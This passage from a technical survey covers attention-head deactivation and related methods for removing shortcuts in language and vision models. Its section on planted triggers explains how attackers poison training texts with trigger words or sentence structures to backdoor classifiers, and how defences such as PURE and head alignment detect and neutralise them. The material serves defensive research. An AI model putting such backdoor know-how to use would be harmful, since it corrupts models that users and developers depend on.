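Correct examples can also mislead a model. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies models that favour a particular label word, the label of the last example in the prompt, or the first option in a multiple-choice question. Favouring the last example's label is a shortcut much like relying on an actor's name, because the order of the examples has nothing to do with the answer. A fixed preference for the word "positive" is less clearly a shortcut in this sense, because no feature of the input triggers it.

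Head 16.29 in Llama-2 7B shows how an order effect can arise. Zhou and colleagues gave the model one positive and one negative example, followed by each of 40 new reviews in turn. The head attended much more to the last example whatever the new review's sentiment, and its output favoured that example's label. When they reversed the order of the examples, the head still attended more to the last one. Head 16.19 gave the two examples about the same attention on average, but usually attended more to the one whose label matched the new review's sentiment. Choosing the label of whichever example got more of this head's attention would have classified 35 of the 40 reviews correctly.

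UniBias looks for components like 16.29 by running a sample of inputs and computing how much each component adds to the logit of each label. It removes a component that meets three criteria:

- It is related to the label. The logits it adds to the label words, summed over the labels and averaged over the inputs, exceed a threshold.
- It is biased, meaning that it adds more to some labels than to others.
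- It has low variance, meaning that it adds nearly the same logits whatever the input. UniBias measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

The published formula for the bias criterion can't be what the program computes. The formula averages the signed differences between the label logits and their mean, which always add up to zero. It would make sense with absolute or squared differences.

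Three invented heads show how the criteria work together. The pairs are the logits that each head adds to "positive" and "negative".

| Head | On positive reviews | On negative reviews | Coefficient of variation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3.0, 1.0) | (3.1, 1.1) | 0.02 | Remove |
| Q | (3.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 3.0) | 0.50 | Keep, because it responds to the review |
| R | (0.03, 0.01) | (0.03, 0.01) | 0 | Keep, because it hardly affects the labels |

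Head 16.29 resembles P as long as the prompt stays the same, because the last example then always has the same label. Reversing the order of the examples makes the head favour the other label. UniBias therefore repeats the search for each prompt.

The low-variance criterion also makes UniBias unsuitable for finding the heads behind a shortcut based on an actor's name. UniBias typically uses 20 labelled inputs per class, or 40 film reviews in total. A name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews would probably not appear in that sample. If it did, the head's output would vary more, making UniBias less likely to remove the head. Path patching has the opposite limitation, because it cancels whatever a head writes regardless of the name.

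Zhou and colleagues choose the thresholds that make the average label logits on the sample as equal as possible. This suits a test set in which all labels are equally common. If 90% of the reviews the model classified in practice were positive, equal averages might not be the right goal.

UniBias also removes feed-forward vectors from the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the text determines only the weights. A vector that raises the score of "positive" more than that of "negative" and always receives a similar weight therefore adds a constant preference for "positive". The paper tests removing heads and feed-forward vectors separately on Llama-2 7B, with one example per class in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The averages for heads alone and vectors alone are calculated from the results on the 12 datasets.

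| Removed | Average of 12 datasets | SST-2 | TREC | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.1 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 53.8 |
| Feed-forward vectors | 68.4 | 94.2 | 73.0 | 54.6 |
| Heads | 69.7 | 94.2 | 80.7 | 52.8 |
| Both | 70.5 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 55.0 |

Removing heads alone gains 2.6 points, twice the 1.3 points from removing vectors alone. On SST-2, either intervention gives almost the whole gain, which suggests that they correct the same overall preference. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types, nearly all the improvement comes from removing heads. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, removing heads alone lowers the score by one point.

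The gain is modest compared with a simpler alternative, calibration, which adjusts the output probabilities without changing the model. The best of the three calibration methods that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged 68.7%. But UniBias made accuracy more stable. On SST-2, the standard deviation over five choices of examples fell from 6.0 points to 0.6.

With Llama-2 13B, the average rose from 72.5% to 75.5%. The score fell only on AGNews, a set of news articles, by half a point. COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, contributed 1.3 of the 3 points gained, but its test set has only 100 questions.

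The number of heads removed depends on the prompt and the dataset. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues removed a fixed set of eight heads that often met the criteria, including head 16.29. Average accuracy on six datasets rose from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method. They did not compare this with removing eight random heads. That comparison would be useful because a change in average accuracy is weaker evidence of a specific mechanism than a smaller gap between matched inputs.

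The effect probably isn't peculiar to Llama-2, which came out in 2023, since Saha Roy found similar background effects in the newer Qwen3-14B.

### Content effects in reasoning

A model's reasoning can also depend on details that should not matter. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 language models short scenarios about everyday events. In one, some food or drink is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the item gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder" because the item isn't on the stove. About 79% of people answered correctly when the item was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Gemma-4-12b, the model that Studdiford and Lupyan studied most closely, was even more sensitive to such changes than people.

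"Stew" works like a shortcut in this scenario because stews and stoves are usually associated with heating. To find the heads that respond to such words, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed the relation that determines the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three changed only an irrelevant detail, such as a painting to a mountain. For each head, they estimated how much patching in its output from a variant would change the logit difference between the correct and wrong answers. A head is content-sensitive if changing the detail has a large effect relative to changing the relation, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true.

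They zeroed growing sets of heads at every token position, up to half the heads in the model. For each size, they compared the most content-sensitive heads, the most abstraction-sensitive ones and five random selections from the rest. Removing content-sensitive heads most lowered the correlation between the model's answers and people's, even when the set was small. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads lowered it less than removing random heads did.

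This experiment examined why models resemble people, and it did not produce a fix. A lower correlation with human answers could in principle be an improvement, since people answered only 71% of the questions correctly, and the strongest models scored up to 90% while resembling people less. But removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the average logit difference in favour of the correct answer more than removing either of the other kinds did. If those heads had carried only misleading associations, the difference should have risen.

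A likely reason is that the content of a scenario is usually evidence for the answer. A glass is more likely than a cushion to break when it falls, so a head that attends to the noun helps with many questions and misleads on a few. But an actor's name alone gives no reason to expect praise or criticism in a particular review.

Part of the extra damage may also come from where the heads are rather than what they respond to, because content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers and the random sets were not matched by layer.

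A correlation over many scenarios also can't show whether the model still treats coffee and stew differently. A test of whether deactivating heads fixes this would measure the difference in accuracy between such pairs before and after deactivation, as ACAC does for actors' names.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a shortcut planted by an attacker. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word or an unusual sentence structure, to some training texts and gives those texts a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally unless a text contains the trigger. Defenders measure clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary texts) and the attack success rate (the share of texts with the trigger that receive the attacker's label).

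PURE, a defence from 2024, removes heads whose attention concentrates abnormally on a trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Against BadNets, an attack triggered by a word, PURE lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 17.0% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 90.6%. Against HiddenKiller, which is triggered by a sentence structure, the success rate fell only from 94.2% to 35.3%. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to attention spreading over many tokens when a whole sentence is the trigger.

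Their own method is to look for heads that resemble one another. They observed that many heads in a backdoored Llama-2 model attend to nearly the same tokens when the trigger is present. They measured this with the cosine similarity between heads' attention patterns, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional. When the trigger was a word, the 99th percentile of these similarities rose from 0.915 on clean texts to 0.992 on texts with the trigger.

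Similarity alone would also flag harmless heads, such as the many that mostly attend to the first token. Jin and colleagues therefore combine it with a measure of importance, based on how strongly the training loss responds to the head's output:

$$S = 1 - \big[\alpha \cdot \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{importance}\big]$$

The similarity is the head's highest similarity to any other head, and the importance is a fraction of the largest importance in the model. A head is suspicious if $S$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and safe if $S$ is above $1-\tau$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.3$, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and an importance of 0.8 has a score of about 0.1, so it is suspicious.

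The method trains suspicious heads to attend like the average safe head, rather than switching them off. It then fine-tunes the model on a few clean texts, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads so that the backdoor does not return. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews as percentages, averaged over five attacks using the individual scores.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
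|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 94.2 |
| PURE | 87.7 | 26.0 |
| Alignment only | 83.2 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.6 | 60.5 |
| Alignment and fine-tuning | 89.7 | 16.9 |

Alignment does the most to break the link between trigger and label, but it lowers accuracy by seven points, presumably because heads whose attention resembles an average no longer perform their specific functions. Fine-tuning recovers most of that accuracy but also weakens the backdoor on its own, so we can't attribute the whole fall from 94.2% to 16.9% to the choice of heads. The main results don't include a comparison that applies the same procedure to randomly chosen heads.

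An attack success rate of zero is unrealistic with two labels. A model with no backdoor and 90% accuracy would still give the attacker's label to about 10% of the reviews that should receive the other label. The combined method's 11.2% against BadNets is therefore close to the best possible result. Llama-2 7B was harder to clean on the same task, with success rates between 18% and 26% after the full treatment.

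Whether this approach would work for natural shortcuts is uncertain. A successful trigger decides the label in nearly every text, whereas an actor's name often competes with the rest of the review. A weak shortcut may involve too few heads to make attention patterns noticeably alike. The method also needs a text that contains the trigger, but Jin and colleagues propose monitoring every incoming text for unusually similar attention patterns, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance.

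### Backgrounds in image classification

Image classifiers can rely on a picture's background much as a language model can rely on the actor's name. The Waterbirds dataset has pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, each against a background of water or land. A model that relies on the background does well when the bird and the background match and badly when they don't.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy. One divides the test images into groups by bird and background, computes the accuracy in each, and takes the lowest:

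$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}(g)$$

For ActorCorr, the four groups would be positive and negative reviews with either shortcut actor. Deactivation raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.6% to 61.8%. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show how much of a poor result comes from the shortcut, because the group may be difficult for other reasons. It is best to report it with average accuracy.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) applied a head-based correction to CLIP, a model that compares images with text, in *Debiasing CLIP*. CLIP turns an image and each class name into vectors and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. The image encoder in the versions they used is a transformer, so one can score each head by how much it favours one class over the other, as with the logit difference in GPT-2.

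Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), uses only images in which the bird and the background don't match. For each image, it records the head that contributes most. A head counts as spurious if it is the top contributor more often in wrongly classified images than in correctly classified ones, and as useful if the reverse is true. For instance, if a head is the top contributor in 40% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers, the 30-point difference counts towards calling it spurious. The Waterbirds validation set provides 240 mismatched images for this step.

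LTC then replaces each spurious head's output with that head's average over the dataset. It also strengthens the useful heads. GPT-4o lists visual differences between the two kinds of bird, CLIP turns these descriptions into directions, and LTC doubles the part of each useful head's output that lies along such a direction. The results therefore reflect both removing heads and adding information about birds.

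TextSpan, a 2023 method, is closer to pure deactivation. It matches each head with text descriptions, and a person then selects the heads that seem to represent backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent, for three sizes of CLIP.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
| TextSpan | 62.3 / 76.7 | 61.8 / 78.5 | 58.7 / 71.5 |
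| LTC | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |
| LTC with predicted backgrounds | 61.8 / 72.0 | 75.5 / 84.0 | 73.7 / 77.4 |

Both methods improved accuracy on the worst group without lowering average accuracy, except that LTC's average fell by 0.1 points on the smallest model when it had to predict the backgrounds. Yeo and colleagues report that replacing the spurious heads' output helps on its own, but less than strengthening the useful heads. Applying both steps to random heads worked poorly. They found no difference between zeros and averages as the replacement value. Correcting only the highest-ranked head improved results significantly.

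Yeo and colleagues also tested head removal alone on a different bias. When a user searches a collection of portraits for "a photo of an evil person", CLIP may return more men than women or the reverse. They divided the over-represented gender's share by one half, took the logarithm, and averaged the result over several words like "evil". In the smallest model, replacing the spurious heads' output lowered this average from 0.313 to 0.168. If the logarithm is natural, the over-represented gender's typical share of the top 1,000 images fell from about 68% to 59%. The average fell much less in the other two models, from 0.301 to 0.262 and from 0.133 to 0.120.

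The spurious heads seem to link backgrounds with bird types rather than just represent the background. When Yeo and colleagues asked CLIP to classify backgrounds instead of birds, a different head mattered most, and removing it hurt that task much more than removing the spurious heads did. Removing only the link is better than removing all information about the background, which the model may need for other questions.

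LTC transferred weakly to CounterAnimal, a dataset that contains photographs of many animals in unusual surroundings. LTC with the spurious heads from Waterbirds raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the model.

### How far the comparison with text goes

A background is comparable to an actor's name because it can correlate with a class in the training data without being part of the bird. Both datasets also include test cases in which the feature is associated with the wrong class. In both models, one can measure what a single head contributes to the choice between two classes.

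Unlike the language model, CLIP's image encoder has no causal mask, so every image patch can take in information from every other patch. A patch of water may contain information about the bird, so a high score at that patch doesn't prove reliance on the water.

A background also covers much of the image. Swapping a name in ActorCorr holds everything else constant, but comparing groups of different images doesn't. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so its bias came from its original training data, where birds and backgrounds presumably go together for good reason. That makes the test more natural than ActorCorr, but the strength of the correlation in training is unknown.

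In another CLIP experiment, a gain on one set of inputs only partly carried over to another. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, searched for heads whose removal improves image retrieval in general, without targeting a particular shortcut. They weakened a head's attention to the image patches instead of zeroing its output. In one test, they did this simultaneously to all the heads that had individually improved results on validation data. Average recall rose by 2.6 points on those data, from 79.9 to 82.5, but by only 1.5 points on the test set. Choosing heads by their benefit on the validation data thus made the benefit look larger than it was.

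Deactivating heads that a genetic algorithm had chosen using ordinary photographs raised the share of searches that returned the right image first from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images. On non-natural images, the share fell from 17.1% to 14.6%, apparently because heads that hurt retrieval on photographs were useful there.

The last table compares the experiments on shortcuts. "Points" are percentage points, and "WGA" is worst-group accuracy.

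| Shortcut and model | How the heads were chosen | Heads changed | Control | Main result | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the prompt, GPT-J | Attention to labels of same-class examples | 5, zeroed | 5 random heads, little effect | Gap down 38.9% | −1.26 points with correct examples |
| Label and order bias, Llama-2 7B | Related to the label, biased, low variance | Varies by prompt, removed | No random heads | +2.6 points from heads alone | Same measure; MNLI −1.0 |
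| Content effects, gemma-4-12b | Response to changed details | Up to half, zeroed | Random and abstraction-sensitive heads | Agreement with people fell most | Average logit difference also fell |
| Planted triggers, BERT (PURE) | Attention concentrated on the trigger | Set by the method, removed | No random heads in the comparison | Attack success 94.2% to 26.0% | −2.6 points |
| Planted triggers, BERT (alignment) | Similar attention and high importance | Set by a threshold, retrained | Fine-tuning alone, 60.5% success | Attack success 94.2% to 16.9% | −0.6 points |
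| Image background, CLIP ViT-B/16 (TextSpan) | By hand, from text descriptions | Selected by a person, removed | No random heads in the comparison | WGA 49.7% to 62.3% | +4.6 points |
| Image background, CLIP ViT-B/16 (LTC) | Lead more often in errors | Set by a threshold, averaged; useful heads strengthened | Random heads, poor results | WGA 49.7% to 73.3% | +2.5 points |

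## How head deactivation fails, and what can be done instead

Deactivating a few heads usually weakened a shortcut without removing it. Later layers may compensate for the missing heads and restore part of the effect, or the remaining heads may also contribute to it. Deactivation can also harm other tasks that need the same heads, and it can fail on texts unlike those used to find the heads. These problems call for different responses, so it helps to know which one is occurring before removing more heads.

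### Later layers that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, other heads copied the name instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then added more to the score of the model's preferred answer, and the late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected of teaching models to compensate.

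Removing a single head is a much smaller change than removing a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models, including GPT-2 small, while the models read ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, they found self-repair, meaning that later components compensated for the missing head. This compensation was incomplete and varied a lot from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

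Self-repair appears as a gap between two measurements. A head's direct effect is what it writes into the final vector, and its total effect is the change in the model's output when someone removes the head and everything after it is free to react. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

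In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

The same comparison works for a logit difference. In the earlier invented example, giving Head 1 its output for a neutral name instead of "Freeman" moved its contribution from −1.95 to +0.90. One runs the model with this replacement and scores every later component before and after:

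| Component | LD before | LD after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 (replaced) | −1.95 | +0.90 | +2.85 |
| A later head | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| A later MLP | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Final LayerNorm | – | – | −0.01 |
| Model's output | −2.50 | −0.66 | +1.84 |

Without any reaction, the output would have moved to +0.35 and the label would have changed to "negative", which is correct. Self-repair is 1.84 − 2.85 = −1.01, so the model undid 35% of the change and still answered "positive". Path patching along direct routes would not reveal this self-repair, because it stops later heads from reacting. A head can therefore rank high in the search but have less effect than expected when removed.

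The LayerNorm row is small here, but it can be large for a single logit. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component did anything different. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough indication.

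This kind of self-repair matters less for a shortcut because the rescaling multiplies both labels' scores by the same factor. Apart from the effect of a constant bias term, this can't change which label scores higher, so it can't bring back the wrong labels that ACAC counts. It can still distort an estimate of a head's importance.

The MLPs are a more serious concern because they can offset much of the effect of removing a head. Suppose that a head adds $x$ to a label's score and a later MLP neuron responds by subtracting 0.7$x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3$x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest one made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. These neurons differ between prompts, so it is hard to choose a fixed set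 to remove along with the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens.

Self-repair restores a shortcut only if the compensating component responds to the name. A later head may instead shift towards "positive" because of something else in the review. To tell these cases apart, one can deactivate the Label Heads and repeat the name swap. Any head whose response to the name has grown is a candidate for deactivation in the next round. On ActorCorr, ACAC fell from 30 to 6, so compensation can't have restored much of the shortcut overall, perhaps because few components come after heads in the last two layers.

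The replacement value also affects the measurement. For a head in Pythia-160M, the LayerNorm ratio was above 1 on 91% of the examined tokens when the replacement came from another text, and on all of them when the replacement was zero. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding LayerNorm fixed during the test.

### Other heads that carry the same signal

A shortcut can also survive the removal of a head even if no other component reacts. Suppose three heads each push a review 1.5 towards "positive" because of the name, while the text pushes it 2.0 towards "negative". The logit difference ("negative" minus "positive") is −2.5. Removing one head raises it to −1.0, and removing a second raises it to +0.5. The first removal doesn't change accuracy, although the head's direct and total effects are both 1.5. Measuring only accuracy would make that head look irrelevant, so it is better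 to track the logit difference as more heads are removed.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, attribute a null result to this kind of redundancy. Chest X-rays often have text in one corner, such as a hospital code, and a classifier can learn to associate the code with a diagnosis. In an image transformer with 144 heads, they found that head 8.10 attended more than twice as much to the top-left corner as to the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they filled the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the rest.

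Next, they removed the head from a version of the model trained to diagnose chest X-rays. In a second test, they also removed heads 7.2 and 9.3, whose attention was unusually focused. The table shows how many predictions changed.

| Heads removed | All images | Images where 8.10 favours the corner | Other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| 8.10, 7.2 and 9.3 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

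Removing these heads changed slightly fewer predictions in the 123 images, and neither difference is statistically significant. If the classifier had relied on the corner text through these heads, removing them should have changed more. Removing 8.10 from a second classifier changed just one prediction in 200.

The evidence doesn't establish Muhumuza and Kalenzi's conclusion that the signal is strong but spread over more heads than they removed. The texture test measured where one head attended, not what the classifier predicted, so the classifier may never have used the text. Heads 7.2 and 9.3 are weak candidates, since neither put more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch and the paper reports nothing linking them to the corner. Without a comparison with random heads, it is hard to tell whether changing 10% of the predictions is a lot. Removing head 8.10 changed only ten predictions,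 six in one group and four in the other, so the test could have detected only a very large difference between the groups.

A better test would first fill in the corner containing the text and count how many diagnoses change. If hardly any do, the text has little influence on the output, however much attention it gets. If many do, the next step would be to repeat the comparison with the heads removed. An effect of the same size would suggest redundancy or self-repair. Scoring the remaining heads before and after the removal would show which, because only repairing heads change their output in response.

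If removing more heads lowers ordinary accuracy before it weakens the shortcut, the shortcut is spread across too many heads for deactivation to work, and changing the training is the better option.

### Heads that also do useful work

Deactivating heads can fully remove a shortcut and still do more harm than good if the model also uses those heads for something else. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a case similar to copying wrong labels. They gave Gemma-2 9B a list of sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3, and then a new sum. After 16 examples, the model followed the pattern 86% of the time.

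Path patching identified six heads that carry the extra step from the examples to the new sum. Replacing their outputs with outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums stopped the model from ever adding the extra one, and it got every sum right. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The result fully meets the usual standard for a repair, which is a large change, an effective control and full accuracy on the ordinary task.

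But the heads also help when shifting an answer is correct, as in addition in base 8 or a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance further along the alphabet. On base-8 sums where both digits differ from the base-10 answer, the intact model got both right in 16 of 100 cases, and without the heads it got none. Where only the last digit differs, it went from 14 correct to none. These losses are small in absolute terms because the model was already poor at base 8. The heads also wrongly changed 7 of 100 answers that were the same in both bases.

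Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing the heads that copy false answers could damage abilities of this sort. They are arguing by analogy, since the false induction heads were in GPT-J and they did not show that the same heads do both jobs in one model. The warning is still plausible, because a head that picks up a rule from examples would do so whether the examples are mistaken or the user wants an unusual rule.

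General benchmarks may miss this damage because few of them contain ciphers. The tests should include tasks that use the same operation as the shortcut. For heads that read actors' names, one could ask the model who appears in a film, or use the Mary and John task. If the model fails these tasks after the repair, one option is to deactivate the heads only when a tagger finds a name in a film review. If the model is a classifier that only labels reviews, it hardly matters whether other tasks use the same heads.

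### Roles that do not carry over to other prompts

Calling an attention head a "shortcut head" implies that it will do the same thing on untested texts. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined how much the usual evidence supports such claims, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and dates.

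Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads' outputs, and restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from this evidence alone that the leading head represents the operation.

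Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head had therefore carried over something about the source prompt in general rather than the instruction to add.

None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed, although the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method may also miss some real transfers. A vector known to carry a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The study shows that the first three kinds of evidence can all be present when the fourth is missing, but it doesn't prove that the heads lack a transferable role or show that they change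 roles between prompts.

Other heads pass a test of this kind, such as the eight whose outputs Saha Roy copied between patients' summaries. A researcher could test the Label Heads similarly by copying their outputs at the end of a review that names the Bad actor into a different review with a neutral name. As a control, the researcher would replace the actor's name in the first review with a neutral one and copy the outputs again. If both copies shift the label equally, the heads are carrying the first review's general sentiment, and only an extra shift from the original review's outputs is due to the actor.

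Deactivation can work even if the heads don't pass this test, because they only need to matter on the texts where the model will run. The evaluation therefore has to include those texts. ActorCorr, for example, uses two-sentence windows, and in full-length reviews more of the actor's influence could reach the label through pronouns and punctuation. If ACAC falls on the short texts but not on the long ones, the search for heads needs to be repeated on long texts. It also needs to be repeated after any further training, because the leading heads differed between models that started from the same GPT-2.

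### Penalising reliance on attributed words

An alternative is to change what the model learns, whichever heads would have carried the shortcut. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, use token attribution during training for this purpose. DBR stands for divergence-based regularization, and it has three steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier in the usual way, and use Integrated Gradients to find the three words in each training example that contribute most to the correct label.
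2. Train a very small network to predict the label from those three words alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the example is to contain a shortcut.
3. Train a new classifier on each example together with a copy in which the three words may be hidden. The more confident the small network was, the more often DBR hides them.

The loss in the last step has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}},\, p_{\text{original}})$$

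The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the two predictions differ, and $\lambda$, set to 1.5 or 3, is its weight in the loss. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a review with Freeman's name and 0.4 with the name hidden, the JSD is about 0.15, which adds 0.22 to the loss when $\lambda$ is 1.5. If hiding the name lowers the probability only to 0.88, the penalty is less than 0.001.

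Li and colleagues tested DBR on three tasks in which a model compares two sentences. Each task has an ordinary test set and at least one on which common shortcuts fail. HANS, for instance, tests whether a model assumes that sentences sharing many words agree in meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | DBR | DBR, words always hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary) | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
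| HANS (shortcuts fail) | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| FEVER (ordinary) | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| FEVER Symmetric v1 (shortcuts fail) | 55.1 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| QQP (ordinary) | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| PAWS (shortcuts fail) | 33.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

DBR gains 4 to 8 points on the hard test sets with almost no loss on the ordinary ones. However, its accuracy on PAWS is still only 41.8%, worse than guessing between two labels. An older method, giving less weight to examples that are easy for a biased model, reached 57.4% on PAWS but only 85.2% on QQP.

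The weak point is the assumption that highly attributed words are shortcuts. In a film review, the top three may well be "wonderful", "moving" and "funny", and a model that predicts the same label without them has learned to ignore good evidence. Hiding the words only in suspicious examples reduces the problem, which probably explains why it works better than always hiding them. The problem remains because the small network can also predict the label confidently from a few genuine sentiment words.

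DBR is therefore better suited to frequent shortcuts than to rare ones. The small network for MNLI learned from only 2,000 examples, and a sample that size would include few reviews with a rare name, a problem AT2 shares. Nearly all of the penalty would fall on words unrelated to the name. If the suspicious names are already known, hiding only those makes more sense. HTA could supply the attributions for a decoder like GPT-2 with little computation, but a new test would be needed to show whether the BERT results carry over.

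### Removing features instead of whole heads

When a head carries both the shortcut and useful evidence, a smaller unit of removal would help. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognizable thing, such as a wet background or a particular actor. For a vector $x$,

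$$x = \sum_k f_k(x)\, n_k + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $n_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $f_k(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. To remove a feature, one subtracts $f_k(x)\,n_k$ and leaves everything else in place.

This fits well with HTA. The label content of a position is linear in the vector that the head reads, so it splits further into one score per feature:

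$$LD(x_j W_{VO}) = \sum_k f_k(x_j)\, LD(n_k W_{VO}) + LD\big((b + \epsilon(x_j))\, W_{VO}\big)$$

Here $x_j$ must be the kind of vector the autoencoder was trained on, and any later LayerNorm rescaling applies equally to all the terms. In the earlier example, "Freeman" had a label content of −4.0 for Head 1. Of this, −3.5 might come from a feature for the actor and −0.9 from one for praise earlier in the sentence, with +0.4 left over. Removing the first feature would change the name's label content to −0.5 and keep the evidence from the earlier praise. This extension of HTA follows from the algebra, but it would need testing on a trained model.

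Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, applied feature removal to CLIP. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer and suppressed features linked to an unwanted cue. They report that CLIP got better at telling birds apart regardless of background, recognizing gender regardless of hair colour, and resisting misleading words written on a picture. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

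They also measured how many features give precise control over the output by setting one feature at a time to a high value and observing how the probabilities of about 5,000 concepts changed. A feature scores 1 if all the probability goes to a single concept and about 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1. The proportion was similar among the model's own neurons, but there are far fewer neurons than features. In a sample of a quarter of each, features gave control over about 550 concepts, compared with about 50 for neurons.

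These figures are encouraging but only indirectly relevant to repairs. Setting a feature to an extreme value tests whether it can produce a concept, but repairing a shortcut requires that removing the feature also removes the concept. It may not, because the model may represent the same concept through several features or in whatever the autoencoder misses. A feature that looks specific may also stand for unrelated things that the test vocabulary can't distinguish.

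Joseph and colleagues report that each token in GPT-2 activates only about 20 to 50 features, compared with 300 to 700 for an image patch in CLIP. One could therefore individually test every feature that is active at an actor's name. These may not include a feature for that actor, because an autoencoder is less likely to learn one for a name that is rare in its training data. Training it on text with many examples of the suspected names should make such features more likely.

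An advantage of removing a feature from the residual stream rather than from one head's input is that every later component reads the changed vector, so backup heads can't recover the information from that position. They can still get it from a pronoun or a full stop that picked it up in an earlier layer.

### Training with randomised names

The most direct remedy for a shortcut based on names is to break the correlation in the data. ActorCorr's review templates make this easy. One can fill the name slot in every training review with a new name of the right gender, drawn independently of the label, and train the classifier from the original GPT-2. Names are then uncorrelated with the label, so there is no association for the model to learn.

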